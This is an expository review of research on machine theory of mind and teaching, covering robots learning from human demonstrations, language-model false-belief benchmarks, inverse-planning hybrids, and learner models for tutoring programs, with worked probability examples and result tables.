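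The proof compares the two mistakes but doesn't establish which robot is better on average, because that depends on how many people teach deliberately. With the figures above, the pedagogic robot does better only if more than about 78 percent of people do.

Data from real people further weaken the case for the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were teaching, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Its model of human teaching was good, with settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match these demonstrations.

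Their explanation is that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot's performance more. But it made no difference to let the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what those actions mean.

A literal reading therefore seems the safer default for a machine that doesn't know its users, and such a machine still benefits when people do teach it. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on making robots easier for people to teach.

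### How the learner's signals change the lesson

A robot can make itself easier to teach by showing what it needs. De Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), in *Why Robots Should Be Social*, had 38 people teach a robot with a childlike projected face to sort animals into categories such as "mammal" and "insect". In each of 50 rounds, the teacher saw three animals, chose one without saying which, and named its category. The robot then guessed which animal the teacher meant. For half the teachers, the robot first looked at the animal least like those it already knew and said something like "I would like to learn this one".

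These teachers chose the robot's preferred animal 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Their robots guessed correctly in 62.6 percent of rounds, compared with 56.6 percent for the others. The gain is modest and may not have come from teachers following the robot's requests, since those who followed them more often were barely more successful (a correlation of 0.09). The benefit appeared among women but not men, but each subgroup had only about ten people, so this result needs repeating.

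Teachers adapted even to the robot that made no requests. Mammals were 40 percent of the animals in the collection but only 33 percent of those its teachers chose. With a robot that made requests, the share was 27 percent.

Having a machine ask about whatever it understands least can backfire when people are free to ignore its questions. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that spent eight months on Instagram asking people about their photos. The program's vision model is long out of date, but the experiment had unusually many teachers, none of whom had signed up to teach.

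The program chose questions using two rewards. One was higher when the vision model's answer was uncertain, and the other was higher when earlier replies suggested that people were likely to reply usefully. Krishna and colleagues also tested versions with only one of the rewards.

The version rewarded only for asking about what it was uncertain of asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people, and the share of its questions that got useful replies fell to 12 percent. The version rewarded only for getting replies got many, but it kept asking about colours and the time of day, which taught it little. With both rewards, the share of useful replies rose from 22 to 33 percent over 236,000 questions, and the vision model reached 39 percent accuracy, against 31 percent for the uncertainty-only version. When people rewrote the questions to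 make them more appealing, the reply rate was 37 percent, so the program came fairly close to human skill at this narrow task.

It did so by predicting which questions people answer, without representing why they answer them. That was enough for asking about a stranger's holiday photos. A machine that repeatedly questions the same teacher might need to infer whether she ignored a question because it was dull, because it was too hard or because she was busy.

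### Briefing an AI and briefing a colleague

People now teach language models mostly by writing instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to plan a months-long project and write two briefs, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes for each brief, and the order varied. All had a lot of experience with AI tools that work on their own for long periods.

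The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. The colleague's briefs gave a goal, some reasons to care about it and a few open questions, while the AI's listed exact outputs, approved sources and points at which it had to stop and report. One participant feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, but expected a colleague to see that the project needed something simple. Another told the AI to report every day but otherwise to "feel free to explore", a permission that no participant thought a human colleague needed.

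The participants expected the AI to follow instructions literally and to keep going when it should stop and ask. Given that expectation, spelling everything out is good teaching, just as it made sense for children to press all 20 buttons on a toy for someone who knew nothing about it. But the participants also believed that the AI could read as much as they gave it, while a colleague's attention was limited, so the extra length of their instructions doesn't measure how little they thought the AI understood.

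Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show whether the AI needed the extra detail. The participants had in mind models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since replaced. The participants' habits may outlast the weaknesses in those models that led to them. They said their ideal AI partner would question the goal and point out ambiguities before starting work.

People can also be wrong about what a machine is able to do. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who lists private files in a project's "ignore" file, which tells version-control software to leave them out. If she assumes an AI coding agent can't read those files, she may unknowingly send confidential data to another company.

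## Do today's language models reason about minds?

Language models can pass simple false-belief tests, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might track what each character in a story has seen and infer from that what the character believes. Or its training text might have contained so many stories about moved objects that it can complete a new one without tracking anyone's beliefs. Either way, its answer would be that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the cupboard where he left it.

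### The early scores

The dispute began with models that are now long out of date. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kosinski (2024), in which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief stories, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many of the stories as six-year-old children do, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models by itself. In the same year, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider range of tests. It matched people on false beliefs and did better than them at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks.

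Ullman (2023) had meanwhile shown that small changes to the stories could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often missed that such a change removes the false belief. A model that had only learned "people believe the label" would make this mistake.

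The failures Ullman reported came from GPT-3.5 and the best early scores came from GPT-4, so the two sides were partly describing different models. Someone reading quickly might also miss the word "transparent", and nobody would conclude from that mistake that the person lacks a theory of mind.

### Testing for a theory instead of a score

Psychologists call theory of mind a theory because it links mental states to behaviour through one set of principles, which people use both to predict actions and to explain them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) sets out three criteria for a system with such a theory. It should be coherent, combining costs, beliefs and desires systematically when it predicts what someone will do. It should be abstract, applying the same principles in settings that look different. And it should be consistent, so that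 its explanations of actions fit its own predictions. A system could be abstract and consistent even if its theory were quite unlike the human one.

One study tested GPT-4o with two small imaginary worlds. In one, a man called Jason stands in the corner of a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open.

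Jason should open the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some that he likes. That exception applies to 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85 percent of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched "always the box" or any other simplified version that left out beliefs, desires or effort, so by this measure it looked coherent.

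The other world is a foreign film festival, where a visitor who doesn't speak the language can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. The puzzle is logically the same, with genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. GPT-4o again matched the human-like model best, but less closely than it had with fruit.

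If GPT-4o were applying the same theory to both worlds, its answers in one should predict its answers to the matching questions in the other. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of answers, where 1 is perfect.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the person will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
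| What the person likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The model's inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well from one topic to another, but its conclusions about someone's taste in fruit barely predicted its conclusions about taste in films.

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had a separate theory for each world by checking whether its answers agreed with each other within a single world. The stricter check used Bayes' rule to calculate, from GPT-4o's own predictions about actions, what it should infer from each action, and compared this with what it did infer. The easier check tested only whether GPT-4o would predict an action from its own explanation of that action. For example, if it infers that a man who waits for the later film likes romance, it should predict that a man with that taste and the same beliefs will wait.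 A single causal model should do almost perfectly on both checks, but GPT-4o fell short in both worlds.

The study reports no human scores on the same checks, so it is hard to judge how serious the models' shortfall is. Some of the difference between the worlds may also be reasonable. Fifty steps is a much smaller nuisance than an extra 85 minutes, so a careful reasoner could be more confident that Jason will cross the room than that the visitor will wait. This can't easily explain the result for desires, which hardly carried over.

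The researchers ran these tests in November 2024, so the results do not cover later models. They tested only GPT-4o, though they expected other language models to perform similarly. They read GPT-4o's predictions from the probabilities it gave to the next word. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make their answers more consistent.

### What newer models get right and wrong

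Many older tests are now too easy to tell models apart. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions, covering 46 kinds of test drawn mostly from psychology. Llama 2 models, from 2023, answered 45 to 55 percent correctly, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, got more than 80 percent. The models averaged 90 percent or higher on many questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks, even with the weak models included.

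The models did worst on questions about what another person can perceive. Their median score was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the models tended to choose a particular wrong answer, perhaps one that described the actual scene rather than what the person could perceive.

Two features of the benchmark make its scores less certain. The models had to answer with only a letter, without writing out their reasoning, which may have hurt them most on questions about who can see what from where. GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the questions. When human annotators disagreed with its answers, the researchers revised or dropped the question, so the final set may suit GPT-5.1 better than other models.

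A model can also give a right answer while being wrong about who knows what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box and, after Bob leaves, moves it to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, yet also answer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice still thinks the ball is in the box.

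In one test, models had to list what every character in 895 short stories believes. The score combines the share of listed beliefs that were right with the share of beliefs on a reference list that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 62 out of 100, though it answered 81 percent of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, came second at listing beliefs but last of nine at answering questions.

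Models listed the facts of a story more reliably than they listed any one character's beliefs. In a separate task, they judged whether a given belief was private to one character, shared by some or known to everyone. Their accuracy ranged from 56 to 75 percent, and GPT-5 scored 67 percent.

Every score depends on which beliefs Claude Sonnet 4.5 included in the reference lists and which ones GPT-5 counted as matches, so Gemini's score of 62 doesn't mean that it missed 38 percent of the beliefs. When Llama 3.3 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much any of them understands.

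### When the mistaken person is the user

Most tests use questions about a character in a story, but a machine that helps someone has to recognise when that person is wrong. James Zou and Mirac Suzgun led a study of this, described in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. The team put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o, and found that even the most powerful often failed to recognise that a person held a false belief. Models designed for reasoning were also inconsistent.

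In Zou's example, a user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10 percent, but ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth.

The model may still have registered the belief, since its reply corrects it. Developers train models to avoid repeating falsehoods, and that training may keep the model from answering a simple question about what the user thinks. The result for the user is much the same either way. Zou points out that advice has to fit the person who receives it, and this matters even more when a language model is teaching.

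### Acting on what someone believes

A helper also has to use what it infers about a person. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures this by sorting test questions into two groups. Explicit questions ask what a character believes, feels or intends. Applied questions ask what the character will do, what will follow from it or whether an action was sensible. The gap is

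Δ = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

The gap between a model's accuracy on explicit questions and its accuracy on applied ones means little without the two accuracies. A model that gets 90 percent of the explicit questions and 70 percent of the applied ones right has a gap of 20 points, while a model that gets 40 percent of each right has no gap despite doing worse on both.

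The cause of the gap is also unclear, because predicting an action requires knowledge of the world as well as of the mind. For example, a model may correctly answer that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the old cupboard but fail to account for the cupboard being too high for him to reach. It will then predict the wrong action.

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose actions in simulated everyday situations and found no clear pattern in which choices it got right. The paper concludes that the model wasn't attributing beliefs to anyone. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

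In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which knowing about the other player's beliefs helps only if it changes what you do. Two copies of a model each play someone with a profession. They see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. As an invented example, suppose the players are a cook and a surgeon and the words are "whisk", "scalpel", "knife" and "house".

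If the surgeon and the cook know each other's professions, both should choose "knife", which relates to both jobs. If only the cook knows the other's profession, and both players are aware of this, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to choose "house", because any other choice relies on information that the other player lacks.

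In a test of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when both players knew or when only one did. Most of the others did so in only 20 to 30 percent of games when one player knew, usually because that player didn't account for how little information the other had. When neither knew, almost every model failed unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

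The answer key for this last condition is debatable. A surgeon might guess from "whisk" that the other player is a cook and choose "knife", and if both players reasoned this way, they would match but get no credit. But in most of the failures, at least one player simply chose the word for their own profession.

The paper says that only frontier models handled the game, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model it tested. The others were a lightweight Gemini and open models with at most 31 billion parameters. The test also used just ten sets of words, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote.

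### Playing against an opponent

GPT-5 did well in a comparison with people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 67 people and several language models played an employee who chose in each round whether to work or shirk. At the same time, a program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The program learned from the player's choices and anticipated how the player would react to its own choices. To do well, a player had to consider how each choice would affect what the employer did next.

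The researchers gave some models an extra instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows average points per round.

| Player | Chose directly | Predicted the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |

The human average was between GPT-5's score and GPT-4.1's score with the extra instruction, and didn't differ significantly from either. GPT-5 didn't get the instruction because it already reasons before it answers.

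The models may not have made these gains by thinking about the employer's mind. DeepSeek and Gemini scored much higher when they made predictions, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to score more, so some of the benefit may have come from becoming harder to predict. The clearest evidence of better reasoning about the employer comes from GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance.

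In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outperformed the 184 people who played. The opponents were programs that reasoned to different depths, from following simple habits to anticipating what the player expected them to do, and GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each opponent. The people had three seconds to make each move, which gave them little time to reason deeply.

Sohail and colleagues prefer games to stories because researchers can compare a player's choices with formulas for different kinds of reasoning. In the inspection game, people's choices best fitted a formula in which players consider their influence on the opponent. This comparison gives better evidence than a score alone, but it still examines only behaviour. A model could make the choices that the formula predicts without performing the calculation.

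### Letting a planner do the inference

Several researchers use a language model to suggest possible explanations for an action and inverse planning to infer which are likely, as Zandonati and colleagues did for their robot. They chose inverse planning for the inference because it uses the same assumptions to predict actions and to explain them, which makes it consistent by design.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, divide the work as follows.

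1. A language model proposes hypotheses, such as 20 possible sets of food preferences.
2. For each hypothesis, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action.
3. The person acts, and ordinary arithmetic applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hypothesis.

In one test, a person can see an open Chinese restaurant but walks on until he sees a Japanese one. The Japanese one is closed, so he returns to the Chinese one, passing up an open Mexican restaurant. He evidently likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The hybrid, using GPT-4o, gave this explanation a probability of 48 percent. GPT-4o on its own gave it 1 percent, or 12 percent when the prompt asked it to reason in steps.

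Much of the gain may come from considering each hypothesis separately. After making the separate estimates, GPT-4o did about as well when it applied Bayes' rule itself as when the rule was calculated outside the model. Two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly worse without the outside calculation.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested the hybrid on 300 questions about the goals of someone searching an apartment. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.0 to 67.5 percent, close to people's 74.0 percent. Most of the gain came from questions in which the person's belief had just changed, where accuracy rose from 2.7 to 80.4 percent, above the human score of 65.0. The hybrid helped least when the person held a false belief. Accuracy on those questions rose only from 42.7 to 46.6 percent, while people scored 76.7.

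In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead have the language model write a small formal model of the scene from the instructions and pictures. This includes what the person can see, what they might want and how much effort their actions might take. An inverse planner then draws the conclusions. They tested this on the scenes of the hungry student and the food trucks, and on scenes of an astronaut who crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements.

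| Judgement | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Gemini with the formal model but no planner | Full hybrid | o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Student's desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Value of packages to the astronaut | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Effort of crossing each terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash could describe the scene well enough for the planner to use, but it couldn't reason from its own description. The hybrid did about as well as Baker and colleagues' hand-built model on the students' beliefs, but worse on their desires.

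The hybrid's advantage over o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, was less consistent. o3 came close to the hybrid in four of the five versions of the puzzles with coloured gems and keys, and was slightly ahead in two of those. It fell behind (0.52 against 0.75) in the fifth, where the instructions included a rule that one key could open several doors. In one such puzzle, people took the rule into account and judged two gems about equally likely, but o3 favoured only one.

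Ying and colleagues didn't test o3 with the formal model, so o3's mistakes could have come from misreading the pictures. A stronger language model might also need the planner less. The hybrid reads pictures one grid square at a time and has to be given rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. The language model also writes a new formal model for each scene, so the hybrid's judgments are consistent within a scene but not necessarily across matching scenes.

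### What would settle the question

People who take the scores at face value, as Kosinski did, hold that a system can reason about minds if it answers new questions about beliefs as reliably as people do. If they are right, success should survive changes in wording and setting, and strong models should not keep failing stories like the one about the transparent bag. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success when one player was ignorant supports this view, because familiarity with old false-belief stories doesn't explain that success very well. Its difficulty when both players were ignorant is evidence against the view.

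Sceptics think models have learned which answers tend to go with which stories. Higher scores on familiar tests won't persuade them, because more training on similar text would also raise scores. A model should persuade them if its predictions carry over from fruit to films and if the actions it explains can be worked out from its explanations. Evidence from inside a network could count too, for example if changing its record of what a character saw changed every answer that depended on it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which studies how models handle one person's beliefs about another's, reports interventions inside two open-weight models.

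One weakness in the sceptics' case is that a system can both learn regularities and have a theory of mind. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a network that learned only to predict behaviour, yet it could tell where an agent with a false belief would go.

Other researchers object to the tests. Psychologists designed false-belief tests to rule out the shortcuts that children might use, but language models, unlike children, have read many similar tests. Muchovej and colleagues therefore question whether the tests measure the same thing in a language model as in a child. On this view, a pass or a fail means little until someone shows that it predicts something useful, such as whether the model will notice that its user is mistaken. Such a link can't be assumed, since Bawatneh and colleagues found that a model among the best at listing characters' beliefs was the worst at answering questions about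 the same stories.

The evidence against a general theory of mind is fairly strong for GPT-4o but much weaker for its successors. The tests with the fruit and the films covered only GPT-4o, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, would do. Repeating the tests on these models would take little effort, because predicting actions in each world involves only 243 combinations. The results would show whether the newest models reason about other minds more consistently than GPT-4o did, though not whether they have minds of their own.

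## How can a machine use a model of the learner to decide what to teach?

A tutoring program doesn't need a general theory of mind to take a pupil's beliefs into account. Its designers can give it a learner model, which is an estimate of what one particular learner knows, believes wrongly and wants to learn. The program then chooses lessons in three steps. It estimates what the learner believes from what he has said and done, predicts how each possible lesson would change that, and picks the lesson with the highest expected gain. Write *k* for a possible state of the learner's knowledge. The expected gain from a lesson is then

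Σ P(*k* | his answers) × (his later score with the lesson − his later score without it)

where both scores are for a learner in state *k*, and the sum runs over every state the program considers.

### One wrong answer, two possible causes

Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, when the right answer is 5/6. He may have the misconception that you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms. Or he may know the method and have slipped. The tutor can explain common denominators or set him more practice. The table gives invented numbers for his expected score on later sums.

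| | If he has the misconception | If he slipped |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Explanation | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Practice | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If *p* is the probability that he has the misconception, the explanation gains 0.6 × *p* on average and practice gains 0.1 × (1 − *p*). The explanation is better when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. The threshold is low because the explanation gains six times as much if he has the misconception as practice does if he doesn't. The tutor should therefore explain even if it thinks a slip is five times as likely as a misconception.

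Bayes' rule gives *p*. Suppose one pupil in five has the misconception, and pupils who have it add the tops and bottoms nine times out of ten. Pupils who know the method answer 2/5 only 2 percent of the time. If a pupil answers 2/5, the odds that they have the misconception are (0.2 × 0.9) to (0.8 × 0.02), or about 11 to 1. That makes *p* about 92 percent, so the tutor should explain.

Suppose this pupil got his previous three sums right. A pupil with the misconception gets 10 percent of sums right, and one who knows the method gets 80 percent right, so each right answer multiplies by eight the odds that his mistake was a slip. The probability of the misconception falls to about 2 percent, and practice becomes the better choice.

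If he had given only two right answers, the figure would be 15 percent, and the two lessons would be almost equally good. A question helps most at this point, because knowing for certain which problem he has would raise the expected gain from 0.09 to about 0.17. At 92 percent, certainty would add less than 0.01, so the tutor may as well start explaining. *Ask or Tell* (2020) models human teaching as this kind of choice, where a teacher who is unsure what the student knows can either ask or instruct. Its participants had to balance the two while helping a student build a tower of coloured blocks.

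### What older systems did

Programs have estimated what pupils know for decades. The best-known method, knowledge tracing, keeps a running probability that a pupil has mastered each skill. In its standard form, a wrong answer changes that probability as follows:

P(knows | wrong) = P(knows) × *s* / [P(knows) × *s* + (1 − P(knows)) × (1 − *g*)]

Here *s* is the chance that a pupil who has the skill slips, and *g* is the chance that one who lacks it guesses correctly. If the program starts with a 50 percent estimate that the pupil has the skill, with *s* at 10 percent and *g* at 20 percent, one wrong answer lowers the estimate to 11 percent. The program then raises the estimate a little, because the pupil may have learned something from the attempt.

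This calculation treats 2/5 and 3/7 alike, as wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* that such methods track whether students answer correctly, not why they go wrong. A tutor that relied on knowledge tracing alone would probably set the pupil more practice, which won't help someone who adds tops and bottoms.

Other researchers studied why pupils make mistakes. Brown and Burton's program BUGGY (1978) traced errors in arithmetic to faulty but consistent procedures. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 63 to 82 − 25. The Cognitive Tutor brought this approach into classroom software. It compared each step a pupil took with correct and incorrect rules that its designers had written by hand, and used knowledge tracing to decide when the pupil had practised a skill enough.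 It could often identify a pupil's type of mistake, but only if its designers had anticipated it. It followed fixed policies about hints and practice, and didn't calculate the expected gain from each possible lesson.

Machine teaching, a branch of machine-learning theory, looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner to the right answer. Suppose a learner has to find the dividing line between "low" and "high" numbers from 0 to 1, to within a thousandth. With random examples, the learner needs roughly a thousand. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who already knows where the line is can give just two examples, one just below the line and one just above it.

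The two examples work because the teacher knows exactly how the learner will interpret them, but with people she has to guess. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the method to a robot that demonstrates a skill to a person. The demonstrations get gradually harder, an idea borrowed from human teaching. People also tend to teach with simple examples, and *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a learner has fewer ways to misinterpret these.

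### Do human teachers do this?

Human teachers do this some of the time. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues studied them in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (2024), using a game played on a network of circles. Each circle is worth some points, and links join it to circles in the row below. A student starts at the top and moves down, collecting points, but knows only some of the links. The teacher knows all the links and can reveal one after seeing the student's route.

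In one example, the student passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1 points and earns 4. Another link leads from the second circle to a circle worth 3. The student takes the best route he knows, so he can't have known about this link, and revealing it will raise his score to 6.

The ideal teacher generalises this reasoning. Write *T* for a set of links the student might know, *x* for the link to reveal, and V for the points the student would earn with a given set of links. The value of revealing *x* is

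U(*x*) = Σ P(*T* | route) × [V(*T* + *x*) − V(*T*)]

The first part is inverse planning, used here to work out what someone knows, and the second is the gain from the lesson. In the example, teaching the link from the middle circle is certain to gain the student 2 points. Another link leads to the same 3-point circle from a circle worth nothing. Teaching that link would gain him one point if he already knew how to reach the circle where it starts, and nothing otherwise. If every link was equally likely beforehand to be known or unknown, the expected gain from teaching it is about a third of a point.

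A simpler rule is to reveal the link whose two circles are worth the most in total. In the example, a teacher following this rule would reveal the same link as the ideal teacher (1 + 3 = 4). But if the first circle on the student's route were worth 4 instead of 2, the teacher would reveal the link between the student's first two circles (4 + 1 = 5), and the student would learn nothing because he has just used that link.

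The 2024 study found that the most effective teachers reasoned about what the learner knew. A fuller study by Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, found clear differences between individuals. Some people's choices fitted the effortful reasoning about the learner, and others' fitted simpler rules.

People's strategies also changed with practice and prompting. Those who practised on networks where the reward rule gave the right answer relied on it more, and later did worse on networks where it was misleading. When the researchers asked people to mark three links the student probably didn't know before choosing what to teach, they taught better, and kept doing so after the prompts stopped. Asking them to mark links to the most valuable circles instead pushed them towards the reward rule.

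### Language models in the same game

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave the game to 12 language models, with the networks written out as lists of links. The newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025. Each model usually played as 30 to 40 separate teachers. Each teacher taught 40 students and never learned whether a lesson had worked.

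Most models taught about as well as the better human teachers, and most did worse on the same networks as people. Seven models' scores correlated with people's scores across the networks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

The researchers then compared each teacher's choices with several formulas, including the ideal teacher and the reward rule. The ideal teacher best matched the choices of most models. Results were more mixed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, with different runs of the same model fitting different formulas. The models fitted the simpler rules much less often than people did.

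The prompts that had helped people did not reliably improve the models' teaching. The models could follow the instructions, and when asked to mark three links the student probably didn't know, they tended to mark the right ones. But some models then taught worse, particularly after marking the most valuable circles, and in some cases the decline appeared in the very next answer.

Harootonian and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about the student because it takes effort, so a prompt that does part of that thinking for them makes them more willing to do the rest. A language model may not need to save effort in this way. Many models also already scored close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve. Neither explanation accounts for why some models got worse. These models may have treated the marking as a separate task and not used the result.

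### Why a good fit isn't proof

A model whose choices match the ideal teacher's may still have no estimate of what the student knows. It could have learned to map routes and points directly to good links, as an experienced driver brakes at a bend without calculating. In the first example, even the crude reward rule picks the ideal link, and a more sophisticated rule could match the ideal teacher on nearly every network.

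The scores add less evidence than they seem to. The researchers scored each lesson by dividing its value under the ideal teacher's formula by the value of the best available lesson. Any model that scores well will therefore tend to fit the formula well, however it chose its lessons.

For most models, the full formula did better than two simpler rivals. One left out the student's route, and the other included the route without assuming that the student had chosen it sensibly. These models' choices therefore probably depended on what the route revealed about the student.

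Harootonian and colleagues propose harder tests, including some with students who don't plan in the usual way. Suppose the researchers tell the teacher that a student looks only one step ahead. He might then skip a low-value circle that leads to a high-value one even if he knew the way, so his route would no longer show that he didn't know it. A teacher with a learner model should change its lesson, while one that had learned a direct connection between routes and lessons would probably give the same lesson as before.

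Researchers can also look for a human teacher's model of the learner in the teacher's brain. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples for a learner. They report that brain regions involved in thinking about other minds represented what the learner believed. Researchers could look for a similar representation inside a language model.

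Some researchers doubt that good teaching needs theory of mind. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, argue that the traditional view confuses what teaching does, which is to help others learn, with how teachers do it, which can be by following simple rules. A lesson on fractions can help a pupil whether the tutor chose it by modelling the pupil's mind or by following a rule, but the method matters when the pupil makes a mistake that the rules don't cover.

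### Building the learner model in

Designers who program the learner model explicitly don't have to work out what a network has learned. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a teacher for simulated learners that move around a grid looking for objects. The learners have different goals, and some can see further than others. The teacher doesn't know the goal of the learner it has to help, or how far that learner can see.

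The teacher first watches the learner in a simple grid and uses inverse planning to estimate both. For each of a set of demonstrations for a more complex grid, it then predicts what this learner would see, what the learner would then believe about where things are, and how well the learner would do. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest expected reward for the learner, minus a penalty that increases with the demonstration's length.

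Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full tour of the grid carries a 3-point penalty and lets any learner score 9, for a net 6. A short tour carries a 1-point penalty. A far-sighted learner still scores 9 after it, for a net 8, but a short-sighted one misses things and scores 4, for a net 3. The short tour is the better choice only if the teacher is more than 60 percent sure that the learner is far-sighted.

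Learners did better with this teacher than with teachers that ignored who they were teaching. The advantage grew when the teacher had watched the learner for longer or started with more accurate assumptions about it. However, the researchers gave the teacher a list of possible goals and kinds of eyesight that included the learner's actual ones, and the learners updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the teacher assumed. Predicting how a real pupil will interpret a lesson may be the hardest step.

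*Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) tested a similar approach on both simulated and human students. Its teacher, AToM, infers what a student believed when giving earlier answers, then chooses the next example to make the student's later beliefs more accurate. AToM taught simulated students better than the language models of the time did, in subjects that included fraction arithmetic. With human students, both AToM and the language models did better than a method that picked examples at random.

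### Simulated students who know too much

A machine tutor needs practice and testing before it teaches real pupils, so many designers now ask a language model to play the student. If the simulation were good, the tutor could also use it to predict how a lesson would affect a pupil. But evidence from 2026 suggests that language models are poor at playing novices, at least without special training.

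Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used recordings of ten university students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said and asked it to continue as a novice. The students spoke in fragments, but after one said only "Two atoms", the model set out a formula and a solution in several steps. The model's continuations followed more closely from what came before than the students' own did, and this gap grew when the prompt included the problem and the tutor's feedback.

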